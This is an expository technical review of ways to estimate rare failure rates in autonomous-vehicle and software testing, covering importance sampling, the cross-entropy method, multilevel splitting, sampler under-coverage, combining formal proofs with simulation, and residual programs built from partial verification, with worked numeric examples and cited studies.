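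If the tester makes a miss certain in all four pictures, every run crashes with a weight of 1/10,000, so a single run gives the correct failure rate. In general, the ideal q generates only failing scenarios, in proportion to their real probabilities. Nobody can write it down in advance, because that would require already knowing the failure rate.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method approximates the ideal sampler over several rounds. The tester chooses a family of distributions q(x; θ) with adjustable parameters θ. In each round, the program draws scenarios, keeps the most dangerous ones and makes them as probable as the family allows by picking the new θ that maximises Σ w log q(x; θ) over them. The weights w = p/q correct for the current sampler drawing dangerous scenarios more often than p does.

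For the camera, let θ be the probability of a miss in each of the first four pictures. Suppose the program makes 1,000 runs and keeps every run at least as dangerous as the 50th most dangerous. In the first round, θ = 0.1, as in real use. About 100 runs begin with a miss and only about 10 begin with two, so the 50th most dangerous run begins with one miss, and the program keeps all of the roughly 100 runs that begin with a miss. There may be no crash among them. Their first picture is always a miss, and each of the other three is a miss 10% of the time. The average share of misses is (1 + 3 × 0.1)/4 = 0.325, which becomes the new θ.

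The second round raises θ to about 0.55. In the third, about 92 runs crash, so the program can refit the sampler to crashes alone, and θ reaches 1. Crashes are too rare to find at the start, so the program uses near misses to work toward them.

### Splitting a rare event into commoner ones

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, divides the rare event into stages. A run with four initial misses must first have one, then two, then three, so

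P(4 misses) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 2) × P(4 given 3) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1.

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs. In the usual algorithm, as Corso and colleagues describe it, the program simulates a set of scenarios, sorts them by robustness and discards all but the most dangerous. It copies the remaining scenarios until the set is back to its original size, then changes each copy by small random steps that preserve the real-world probabilities and never make it safer than the current threshold. The share of the new set that passes the next threshold is the estimate of the next factor.

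With 1,000 runs at each of the four stages, the relative standard error would be about 19% if the copies were independent. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the true error is larger. Plain sampling with the same 4,000 runs would have a 67% chance of producing no crash. Splitting needs no formula for q and works better for scenarios described by many numbers, which is why Norden and colleagues have used it on driving software. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several separate ways.

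### A complete driving system on a simulated highway

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to driving in an early large study. To obtain p(x), they trained neural networks to imitate drivers in NGSim, a US government collection of filmed highway traffic. They trained a second network to distinguish the imitations from the recorded drivers, and trained the imitating networks to make the two harder to distinguish. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer of the imitating networks, so that each draw produced a slightly different driver.

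Five such drivers surrounded the tested car on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The search could vary their starting positions, angles and speeds as well as the network weights. The tested car used one of two neural-network controllers, one relying mainly on lidar (laser range measurements) and the other on rendered camera images. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision (roughly the time left before impact if nobody changed course) fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds.

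The learned sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. For the lidar controller at the 0.14-second threshold, 100,000 runs from the learned sampler gave a rate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain runs gave 20 per million with a standard error of 14.1. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match that precision. This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used to learn the sampler. Learning it would save runs overall only if a team used it many times or on much rarer events.

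For the camera controller, O'Kelly and colleagues compared 50,000 cross-entropy runs with 50,000 plain-sampling runs at four thresholds. The cross-entropy estimate was lower at all four, by between a third and a little over a half. At the 0.24-second threshold, it was 19 per 100,000 with a standard error of 3.1, against 43 with a standard error of 9 for plain sampling. The four thresholds share the same runs, so this is close to a single comparison, and chance may explain some of the gap. A sampler that rarely generated some kinds of dangerous run would also give lower estimates.

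### Newer samplers and a crash rate for Autoware

A tester can also steer the sampling with a surrogate model, a stand-in that needs little computation to predict which scenarios will fail. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes this as common practice when each simulation takes a lot of computation. However, the surrogate may be wrong about the system under test. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, reduce that risk by retraining the surrogate during the test and drawing a fixed share ε of scenarios from p(x), whatever the surrogate predicts.

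The random share ε limits the weights to at most 1/ε, the weight of a scenario that the surrogate classifies as safe, where q(x) = εp(x). With ε = 0.2, no weight can exceed 5, and if the surrogate flags 1% of ordinary scenarios as dangerous, a flagged scenario has a weight of about 0.0125. Yang and colleagues use the weights to correct the surrogate's training when tests are scarce, rather than to report a failure rate.

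The experiments tested the method on three simulated tasks, none of which involved driving: three agents chasing prey, three agents moving to landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged robot crossing rough ground. The table gives recall, the share of real failures that the surrogate flagged, before testing and after 150,000 tests, with different proportions of the tests chosen at random.

| Task | Before | No random share | 20% random | 50% random |
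|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing prey | 56% | 10% | 24% | 42% |
| Reaching landmarks | 37% | 40% | 51% | 67% |
| Walking | 41% | 4% | 27% | 45% |

Without random scenarios, the surrogates for chasing and walking eventually missed at least 90% of failures. They had trained mostly on scenarios they already flagged, and their precision rose as their recall fell. Random scenarios kept recall higher, but in the chasing task it did not return to its starting level even when half the scenarios were random.

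The most complete recent rate estimate for a driving system comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive itself under set conditions, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test town. In the companion paper, *Part I* (2026), they argue that a fixed list of scenarios is not enough for neural-network software, whose behaviour can vary between runs, and that regulators need an overall crash rate. They start with simulated ordinary traffic, train the other vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, and remove the resulting bias by importance sampling.

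The researchers first compared the simulated ordinary traffic with Michigan records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types was similar. Autoware crashed about 3 times per thousand miles, or roughly 1,000 times as often. The test also revealed that the car stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and the developers then fixed the problem.

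A crash every 330 miles is frequent enough to measure in a simulator by plain sampling. About 33,000 simulated miles would produce a hundred crashes, enough for a 10% relative error. At the human crash rate, the same number of crashes would take 33 million miles. The Autoware result is informative about Autoware, but it doesn't test how accurate the method is for a car as safe as a human driver, where the crash rate is hardest to estimate and to check.

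### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Let X be the error in a car's distance estimate, measured in standard deviations and following a bell curve centred on 0. With a probability of about 0.00003, the car overestimates the distance by 4 or more, brakes too late and hits the obstacle. With a probability of about 0.00135, it underestimates the distance by 3 or more and brakes so hard that the car behind hits it. A tester who knows only about the first kind of crash draws X from a bell curve centred on 4 instead. Half the runs now crash, but the estimated crash probability settles near 0.00003, about 44 times too low. After 10,000 runs, the calculated relative standard error is only about 2%.

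The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible test campaigns is correct. That average depends on runs with an error of −3 or below, which this sampler produces about once in 800 billion runs and which have weights of at least 480 million. Almost every actual campaign misses them and produces the same wrong number. The standard error does not reflect this problem, because the program calculates it only from the runs it has made. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns language models, uses the term under-coverage for a sampler that gives too little probability to some failures.

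Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this two-sided example. They also measured the effect on a two-dimensional problem with two separate failure regions and a known failure rate. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region and underestimated the rate by about 50%, although its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. Splitting underestimated the rate by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method with two bell curves was accurate, but choosing two requires knowing roughly how many regions to expect.

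The second test used a car-following rule behind a human-driven car with 15 random accelerations. The true crash rate for this test is unknown. Splitting and cross-entropy with one bell curve both gave stable estimates, but these were lower than the estimates from a sampler with 64 bell curves. Since missing a failure region usually lowers an estimate, this is good evidence that the stable estimates were wrong.

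### Checks on a rate estimate

Running several different samplers is therefore a useful check, although they may all miss the same region. A tester can also raise the danger threshold until the event is common enough for plain sampling, then compare the plain and guided estimates, as O'Kelly and colleagues did. Agreement at that threshold doesn't guarantee agreement for rarer events, which may happen in a different way.

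Mixing in ordinary scenarios, as Yang and colleagues do, gives firmer protection. If 20% of runs are random ordinary scenarios, the overlooked rear-end crash in the distance example would appear about once in 3,700 runs, with a weight of at most 5. A one-in-a-million kind of failure that no one has thought of would still take five million runs on average, because the search would find it only through the random runs, at a fifth of the speed of plain sampling.

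Dietrich and colleagues offer an estimator with a finite-sample guarantee, which bounds the error at a chosen confidence level for the number of runs actually made. Arief and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the failure rate. They assume that any scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails. This holds for the braking car with a perfect camera, where higher speed and shorter distance always make it harder to stop in time. If a car at 20 m/s stops safely from 50 m, every slower car that starts at least as far away is safe too. Counting every scenario not shown to be safe in this way as a failure gives the upper bound.

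In practice, a trained neural network draws a smoother boundary that still includes every possible failure under this assumption. The program then finds the most likely point in each part of the enclosed region and samples around those points. In the two-dimensional test, the bounds always contained the true rate, even though the training runs came from the sampler that had missed a region. The distance-error example breaks the assumption if the tester ranks extremeness from large negative to large positive errors, because errors at both ends cause failures and those in the middle are safe. The tester can fix this by treating the two directions separately, but has to know that both can lead to failure.

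## Theory: how much effort removing proven scenarios can save

The calculations below of what removing proven scenarios can save are original, not published results, apart from those with a named source.

### Plain sampling

Let v be the probability that a scenario drawn from p(x) falls in the proven region, and suppose for now that this region contains no failures. All failures then lie in the residual region, which has probability 1 − v. If the overall failure rate is p, the rate within the residual region is p/(1 − v). A tester who draws only residual scenarios therefore needs about (1 − v) times as many runs as one who draws from all of p(x), whether to find a first failure or to measure the failure rate to a given relative error.

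Removing proven scenarios helps by the same factor when a campaign finds no failures. If N runs in the residual region all pass, the upper bound on that region's failure rate is about 3/N, so the upper bound on the overall rate is (1 − v) · 3/N.

| Probability of the proven region | Clean runs needed to show a rate below one in a million | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | none |
| 50% | 1,500,000 | 2-fold |
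| 90% | 300,000 | 10-fold |
| 99% | 30,000 | 100-fold |

A proof that covers half of real use only halves the work, so large savings require nearly complete coverage.

The closest precedent comes from software analysis. *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, by Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues, combines sampling with symbolic execution. Symbolic execution follows a path through a program with symbols in place of input values, so it covers every input that takes that path. The method samples some paths, analyses them exactly, removes them and samples from the rest. The final estimate is the sum of the exact and sampled results, each weighted by its share of the inputs.

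They illustrate the saving with a program that takes three whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and fails only when all three are 500, which is one input in a billion. The method first removes the 949 million inputs whose first number is above 50 but not 500, and then the 50 million whose first number is at most 50. One million inputs remain, so the failing input is 1,000 times as easy to hit. This matches the factor 1/(1 − v), where v is the fraction of inputs removed, here 0.999.

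Filieri and colleagues also lower the confidence they require for the sampled part. To reach 95% confidence overall after exact analysis of 90% of the inputs, they require only (0.95 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 50% confidence in the rest. After exact analysis of 95%, they require none. This is a poor rule for rare failures, which may all lie in the last 5%. The limit (1 − v) · 3/N avoids the problem because it keeps 95% confidence for the sampled part and scales only the failure rate.

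### Volume and probability

The v in these formulas is a share of probability, which can differ greatly from a share of volume. For example, a proof that covers only the braking car's safe scenarios above 15 m/s covers 41% of the speed-distance rectangle. But if a delivery van exceeds 15 m/s in only 5% of its encounters with obstacles, the proof covers at most 5% of the probability and saves almost no effort in plain sampling.

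A proven region can also be a tiny share of the volume but hold most of the probability. Suppose a scenario has 20 independent disturbances and a proof covers the middle half of each one's range. The proven region takes up 0.5²⁰ of the volume, or about one part in a million. If each disturbance falls in its middle half 99% of the time, a scenario falls in the region with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Excluding the region means a tester who samples from p(x) needs about a fifth as many runs, but a falsification tool that draws its first scenarios uniformly would almost never have entered it anyway.

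Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall failure rate as the sum of the failure rates in each part of the scenario space, weighted by how often real driving enters that part. They cite an old study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that often causes failures.

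The same weighting affects how a tester should divide runs within the residual region. Suppose the region has 100 parts and all failures lie in just one of them. Dividing runs equally gives that part 1% of them. Plain sampling gives it 20% if 20% of real residual scenarios fall there, but only 0.01% if one in 10,000 does. Zhao and colleagues analyze a general version of this comparison and conclude that neither method is always better.

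### Guided search gains less

Suppose a share s of a search's runs would fall in the proven region. If the search otherwise behaves as before, it needs only (1 − s) times as many runs once that region is removed. For plain sampling, s equals v, but for a guided search s may be much smaller.

The gain also has an upper limit. A correct proof removes only safe runs, so if a fraction r of a method's runs already fail, removal can make failures at most 1/r times as frequent. With the imperfect camera described earlier, one plain run in 10,000 crashes, so the gain can be at most 10,000-fold. For the importance sampler that crashes in 24% of runs, the limit is about fourfold. In the truck study by Warner and colleagues, the trained stress-testing agent caused a collision in 94.6% of runs, so even a perfect proof could have raised its collision rate by less than 6%. Such a proof might have helped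 more during training, when collisions were rarer.

### The cost of proving

If a proof takes machine time A and each of N runs takes time t, removing the proven scenarios saves time only when A is less than s · N · t, where s is the share of runs that would have fallen in the proven region. Three million ten-second runs take 347 days on one machine. A proof that covers 99% of the probability would save 344 of those days, so even a proof that takes months of machine time can save time overall. A falsification search of 1,500 such runs takes about four hours. If a fifth of those runs would have been in the proven region, removing it saves 50 minutes. Engineers may want the proof anyway for its guarantee, in which case A should include only the extra time needed to use the proof in the search.

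Part of that extra effort is checking whether each candidate scenario lies in the proven region. With v = 0.99, a tester who samples from p(x) has to draw about 100 scenarios to get one residual scenario. For the braking car, each check is a single inequality. If each check instead needs a two-second reachability calculation, 100 checks and one ten-second run take 210 seconds. Running all 100 scenarios without checks would take 1,000 seconds, so the saving falls from 100-fold to about fivefold.

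Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculate how long an idealised method can take per test and still be more efficient than random testing. The method divides a program's inputs into groups that behave alike and tests each group once. If the goal is to test groups that together contain 90% of the inputs, each test must take less than about 4.1 times as long as a random test. If a random test takes 10 ms, the limit is about 41 ms. In their simulations, the idealised method usually had to be considerably faster than that.

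The limit is much looser when the goal is to find rare failures. Suppose there is time for n random tests, the inputs fall into k groups, and the smallest failing group contains a share q of the inputs. Böhme and Paul then put the limit at (n/k)/(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) times the time a random test takes. For 10,000 tests, 1,000 groups and q of one in a million, this multiple is about 1,000. A tester looking for rare failures can therefore justify far more analysis per test than one who wants to cover most inputs. Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method when it is expected to make more discoveries per unit of time.

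In *Towards Concolic Testing for Hybrid Systems*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2016) apply a similar rule to models that combine software modes with physical motion. Their program estimates how many random runs it would take to reach a new mode, and calls a solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and conditions) only when those runs would take more computation than the solver. In their measurements, each unit added to the formula's length multiplied the solver's time by about 5.6.

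The tests covered heating, navigation, traffic and water-treatment models, with a limit of ten minutes each. Solving one step at a time, the program found a counterexample in all four models, in 4 to 65 seconds on average. Random sampling found none in the traffic model and succeeded only in some attempts on the heating model. The two methods that gave the solver several steps at once found none in any model, because the solver never finished its first problem. Analysis can therefore help the search or stall it, depending on the size of the problem the tester gives the solver.

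### If failures remain in the proven region

Since a proof about a model may not hold for the system under test, let δ be an upper limit on the failure rate in the proven region. After N clean runs in the residual region, the overall failure rate is at most

vδ + (1 − v) · 3/N,

with 95% confidence if δ is certain. With v = 0.99 and N = 3,000, the limit is 0.00001 when δ = 0. Plain testing would need 300,000 clean runs to show the same, so the saving is 100-fold. If δ = 0.0001, the limit rises to about 0.00011, which plain testing could show with about 27,500 runs. The saving is then only about 9-fold.

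Further residual runs hardly help in that case, because even an unlimited number could not bring the limit below 0.000099, the value of the term vδ. Plain testing gets below that value after about 30,300 clean runs, and its limit keeps falling with more clean runs.

Some tests should therefore audit the proven region by running scenarios that the proof marks as safe. If M random runs there produce no failures, δ is at most about 3/M. Showing that δ is at most 0.0001 would take 30,000 audit runs, more than the 27,500 plain runs that would have given the same overall limit without any proof. The proof saves runs only if there is other evidence that the model fits the system, such as measurements of the brakes.

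*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a way to combine such evidence with test results, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that the proven region contains no failures. The least favourable assumption is that the other 10% of belief sits on a failure rate just above 0.0001, where clean runs are most likely to mislead. After M clean audit runs, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001 is

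0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^M).

This reaches 95% confidence after about 7,500 runs instead of 30,000. Adding the 3,000 residual runs brings the total to about 10,500, while plain testing needs 27,500, about 2.6 times as many. The saving is somewhat smaller if both statements must hold together with 95% confidence, and it depends entirely on whether the initial 90% was justified.

A much smaller audit can still detect a badly wrong model. In the car-following experiment by Dietrich and colleagues, 0.845% of the supposedly safe scenarios ended in a collision, so about 355 random runs would have had a 95% chance of including one. An audit near the edge of the set, where the collisions occurred, would probably have needed fewer runs. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* also proposes testing at the limits of each assumption,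 such as those about traffic.

An audit in simulation can repeat the mistake in the proof. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated and a real-world estimate into sampling error in each estimate and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the sampling errors but not the bias. If the simulator gives the car 6 m/s² of braking on every road, as the proof does, a million audit runs will match the proof without testing whether it holds on ice. The audit has to vary the assumed braking or use a real car.

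### What slow detection does to the braking car

The braking proof assumed that the car starts to brake after 0.5 s. If its perception software recognises the obstacle late and braking starts only after 2 s, the car needs 2v + v²/12 metres to stop, where v is its speed. The two stopping-distance curves divide the speed-distance rectangle into three parts. The rectangle's area is 25 × 140 = 3,500. Within it, the area below the prompt-detection curve is about 725, and the area below the slow-detection curve is about 1,372.

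| Distance to the obstacle | Share of the rectangle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5v + v²/12 | 21% | Collision even with prompt detection |
| Between the two curves | 18% | Safe with prompt detection, collision with braking after 2 s |
| Above 2v + v²/12 | 61% | Safe in both cases |

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 55 m from the obstacle, is in the middle part. It stops 11.7 m short if it detects the obstacle promptly, but hits it at 14.8 m/s if it starts braking only after 2 s.

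If a proof assumes prompt detection, it covers 79% of the rectangle. Removing that 79% leaves only the 21% in which the car crashes however well its perception works, so the search would report a crash on every run and the tester would learn nothing about perception. The removed part includes the 18% of the rectangle in which perception decides the outcome, which some driving tests target as the region of uncertainty.

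Removing only the top 61% leaves the middle and bottom parts to search. The tester can also set aside the bottom 21%, where the result is already known, and search only the remaining 18%, an area about 5.4 times smaller than the full rectangle. These percentages are shares of volume, so they do not give the saving for plain sampling from p(x). The top part is safe only if braking starts within 2 s, because a car that never detects the obstacle will crash from any distance.

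### When removal is sound

The proof and the test must concern the same property. The braking proof shows that the car stops short of the obstacle, but not that the car behind can stop too, so a tester looking for rear-end collisions cannot use it to remove any scenarios. Even when two properties are both proven, they may demand conflicting actions in the same situation, as the paper on corroborative verification notes. It proposes testing such cases.

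The proof must also apply to the version under test. A software update that adds 0.2 s to the reaction time moves the edge of the proven region by 4 m at 20 m/s. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that such a change often needs only a small update to the proof, whereas sample-based testing needs expensive repeat runs. This favours proofs for software that changes often, as long as someone updates them.

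Audit results have the same limitation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats test records as evidence for one software version in one set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 m/s. It also shows that missing detail about failures can make safety claims too optimistic, even when the assessor tries to read the records cautiously. For a monitor that can stop a planned manoeuvre, the record should show whether a failure was a needless stop or a missed danger.

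Finally, the tester has to check the proof's assumptions for each scenario. Some are easy to check because the tester sets them. If the scenario specifies a wet road with 3 m/s² of braking, a program can determine before the run that the proof does not apply. Detection time is harder to check because it depends on the software under test. In the braking example, the tester could feed the camera images from the approach to the perception software alone, then skip the full run only if detection comes early enough. This works because the car drives at constant speed until it detects the obstacle, so the images do not depend on later decisions. In traffic, where the car's earlier actions change its camera images, the tester may have to run the whole simulation to find out whether it could have been skipped.

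### Deleting a region or sampling it less

A tester can give the proven region a small share of the runs instead of deleting it. Suppose v = 0.99 and 10% of 30,000 runs go to the proven region. The residual region then gets 27,000 runs, only a tenth fewer than if the proven region were deleted. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester weights each failure in the residual region by 0.01/0.9 = 0.011 and each failure in the proven region by 0.99/0.1 = 9.9.

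If δ is 0.001, the 3,000 runs in the proven region have a 95% chance of showing a failure. If it is 0.0001, the chance is only 26%. Each such failure raises the estimated rate by 9.9/30,000, or 0.00033, so the estimate is noisy, but it is correct on average. If the tester deletes the region, the estimate is too low by v times the true failure rate there, no matter how many runs follow, and the standard error does not reflect this bias.

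Sampling the proven region less, rather than deleting it, is therefore safer for estimating a failure rate. Deleting it does less harm in falsification, where the tester only wants a counterexample and any crash in the remaining region counts. Even then, it is worth looking for failures in the proven region, because a single one shows that the proof does not hold for the system.

### Holes in the search space

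Removing a region of proven scenarios can make a guided search less effective. For example, under slow detection, a braking car is not safe at 5 m/s with 12 m to go or at 30 m/s with 130 m to go. The scenario halfway between these, 17.5 m/s with 71 m to go, is safe because the car needs only 60.5 m to stop. An optimiser moving in a straight line between the two unsafe scenarios would have to cross the removed region. It can go round the region here, but in a larger space the remaining scenarios may form separate pockets, and a search that takes small steps can stay trapped in one.

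Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020) studied a similar problem in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, where the forbidden inputs were unrealistic ones, such as pressing the throttle and brake together. They note that discarding forbidden candidates, known as the death penalty, can work well when the allowed space is convex but does not work well in general. A space is convex if a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Giving every forbidden candidate the same bad score has a related drawback, because a flat score gives the optimiser no direction to follow.

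Their alternatives measure how far each candidate breaks the constraint. One adds the constraint to the specification, so that an input scores below zero only if it is allowed and causes a failure. Another ranks candidates first by how nearly they satisfy the constraint, then by robustness. A faster version doesn't simulate forbidden candidates. On three models with 17 specifications, no approach was always best, though the ones that ranked by the constraint first seemed better on average.

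The faster version suits proven regions because the proof often gives the distance to the edge without extra work. For the braking car, d − 2v − v²/12 is a scenario's safety margin in metres under slow detection. An optimiser can search the proven region for smaller margins without running a simulation, and start simulating once the margin falls below zero.

### Limits on proofs for neural controllers

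All these savings depend on how much a verifier can prove, and for neural networks there is a theoretical limit. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) consider a network that repeatedly observes the state of a physical system and chooses a control action. They prove that whether the system can ever reach a given set of states, such as collisions, is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every such system.

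The proof uses the network to simulate a simple computer with two counters. The computer's program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that takes three numbers, the current line and the values of the two counters, and outputs their next values. The physical system only passes the output back as the next input. The loop reaches the target exactly when the program stops, and computer scientists have long known that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Six hidden layers are enough for this network, or one if it has more inputs and outputs.

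For some physical systems, including those that switch between linear rules of motion, the question of whether a collision can occur is semi-decidable. An algorithm will eventually find a route to a collision if one exists, but may run forever if none does. Such an algorithm is more useful for finding failures than for proving their absence.

The theorem does not rule out a proof for a particular network. It also depends on unlimited control steps and unbounded counters, so it does not apply to every question about the next ten seconds of driving. Even a single pass through a network can be hard to analyse, because deciding whether any input in a given set leads to an output in another is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

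An engineer can divide the scenario space into small pieces and give the verifier a time limit for each. Pieces it cannot settle in time stay in the residual region, even if they are safe. If the verifier settles pieces with a total probability of 90% instead of 99%, the tester needs ten times as many residual runs for the same limit on the failure rate.

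## Experiments on software and chips: testing only what was not proved

A verifier that runs out of time usually reports only that it failed, even if it has already proved most of a program safe. *Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) describes this as by far the most common result of model checkers, which are verifiers that try to examine every state a program can reach. The paper proposes that the verifier instead output a condition, a precise description of the behaviour it has proved safe, so that another tool can work on the rest. Its examples include checking some parts of a system with a model checker and others by testing. This appears to be the earliest detailed version of the proposal to remove proved cases and search the remainder.

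In a 2012 conference paper, also titled *Conditional Model Checking*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues passed conditions between two verification methods. The first tracks the exact value of each variable and ran for at most 100 seconds. The second tracks logical relations between variables and ran on the programs the first had not settled. When the second method started from scratch, the pair solved 67 programs in about 24,000 seconds. When it received the condition and skipped the parts already proved, the pair solved 75 in about 14,000 seconds. Neither method alone found the bug in one 1,231-line program within 15 minutes, but together they found it in 21 seconds.

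With the condition, however, the pair could no longer solve seven programs that it had solved without one. The second method normally saves work by merging similar states, but a large condition, which can have hundreds of thousands of states of its own, prevents this merging.

### How to build a residual program

Few testing tools can read a condition. One solution is to write the remaining work as an ordinary program, called the residual program, which any tool can test. The example below is from *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers* (Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues, 2018), with the layout changed slightly. The symbol % gives the remainder of a division, and the assertion on line 9 is the specification.

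```
 1  int main() {
 2    int val = input();
 3    int out;
 4    if (val >= 0) {
 5      out = val % 2 * val % 3;
 6    } else {
 7      out = -val;
 8    }
 9    assert(out >= 0);
10  }
```

The verifier easily proves the assertion for negative inputs, because the negative of a negative number is positive. It cannot handle the multiplication on line 5, so it leaves the other branch unproved.

It then writes the condition as a small diagram of states, with a program statement on each arrow. From the test on line 4, the arrow for negative inputs leads to a state marked "safe", meaning that everything beyond it is proved. The other arrow starts a path through lines 5 and 9 that never reaches the safe state.

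A second program, the reducer, follows the original program and the diagram in step. It copies each statement until the diagram reaches the safe state, and there it stops copying. In the original, both branches share the assertion on line 9, so the reducer moves the assertion into the unproved branch:

```
 1  int main() {
 2    int val = input();
 3    int out;
 4    if (val >= 0) {
 5      out = val % 2 * val % 3;
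 6      assert(out >= 0);
 7    }
 8  }
```

A correct reducer must keep every run that the condition does not cover and add no run that the original lacks. These requirements ensure that the tester misses nothing, but they are not guaranteed to save any work, because returning the program unchanged also meets them. In this example, a tool that picks random integers would still choose a negative number half the time, although those runs now end at once. A tool that analyses the program path by path benefits more, because the negative branch no longer contains anything to check.

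Loops can make the residual program longer than the original. If the verifier has followed a loop through one round before stopping, the diagram separates that round from later ones, and the reducer must write out the loop body twice. Across the programs that Beyer and colleagues reduced in 2018, the median residual program had 14% as many locations (points between statements) as the original. The best case shrank from 200,253 locations to 127, and the worst grew from 1,934 to 22,325.

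### Seven programs, with and without cutting

*Just Test What You Cannot Verify!* (Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim, 2015) measured how much effort residual programs save a tester. Czech and colleagues ran a verifier for part of the time a full proof would take, built a residual program, and gave it to KLEE, a tool that generates tests by symbolic execution. Earlier work on program partitioning had done the reverse, removing well-tested paths and giving the rest to a verifier.

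They built residual programs either by path cutting, the method shown above, or by slicing. Slicing keeps only the statements that can affect an assertion the verifier has not fully proved. In the ten-line program, it deletes nothing, because the only assertion is still unproved for some inputs and every statement can affect it. However, slicing never unrolls a loop, so its result cannot be longer than the original.

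Czech and colleagues proved that after path cutting, the original program is safe exactly when the residual program is. For slicing, they proved that the original is safe if the slice is.

The seven test programs were two small examples, a search program, a sorting program and three programs built from a collection of known buffer overflows. The times in the table include the partial verification and the cutting.

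| Program | Tests, whole program | Tests, path cutting | Tests, slicing | Seconds, whole program | Seconds, path cutting | Seconds, slicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN/SIGN | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.45 |
| SUM | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4.54 | 4.68 | 5.52 |
| search | 14 | 17 | 14 | 5.51 | 5.73 | 5.73 |
| sort | 19 | 19 | 15 | 11.88 | 12.94 | 12.32 |
| get_tag | 16 | 8 | 6 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 5.10 |
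| mim7to8 | 48 | 79 | 28 | 20.80 | 23.18 | 17.07 |
| esc_uri | 29 | 51 | 26 | 50.56 | 52.50 | 51.35 |

Slicing reduced the total number of tests from 131 to 93, while path cutting raised it to 179, mainly because of unrolled loops. Using both together gave 121 tests and the fastest result for the search program, 5.29 seconds. For four of the seven programs, testing the whole program without cutting was fastest.

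The likely reason is that these tests took very little time. Subtracting the partial verification time from the totals leaves 1.3 seconds or less for testing the whole program in six of the seven cases, too little for slicing to save more time than it used. The exception is mim7to8, where testing the whole program took about 6.5 seconds and slicing plus testing took 2.7.

The 2018 study gave residual programs to three test generators. On 480 programs with known bugs, KLEE alone found 277 of the bugs, and running a verifier first and then KLEE on the residual program found 477. This comparison is too favourable to the combination, because the researchers kept only programs on which at least one generator failed alone but succeeded when combined with the verifier. The verifier also found some of the bugs itself.

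Beyer and colleagues made a fairer comparison with another generator, AFL-fuzz, which makes random changes to earlier inputs. They always ran the verifier first, then gave AFL-fuzz either the residual program or the whole original. Excluding the bugs that the verifier had found alone, AFL-fuzz was faster with the residual program in some cases and slower in others, again because some residual programs had grown. They also found bugs in their reducer that led to wrong results, so the reducer itself needs testing.

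### Recording what the proof assumed

The programs in the 2015 experiment had no errors except integer overflows, which the verifier assumed could not happen. An overflow occurs when a result is too large for the computer's fixed number of digits. KLEE found the overflows that were in the code it received. It could not have found any in code that the verifier had "proved" under its assumption and the reducer had removed.

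The ten-line program has the same problem. A 32-bit integer ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so negating the lowest value gives a number that does not fit. On most computers, the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648, and the assertion fails. A verifier that treats integers as having no size limit would mark the negative branch as safe, and the residual program would leave out the only input that fails.

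*Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2016) presents a remedy. The researchers worked with Clousot, a Microsoft program analyser that deliberately ignores overflow and some other possibilities to keep the analysis fast and avoid false alarms. They recorded each of Clousot's assumptions next to the code it concerned, rather than accepting a plain "verified", and then steered the tests toward runs in which an assumption might be false.

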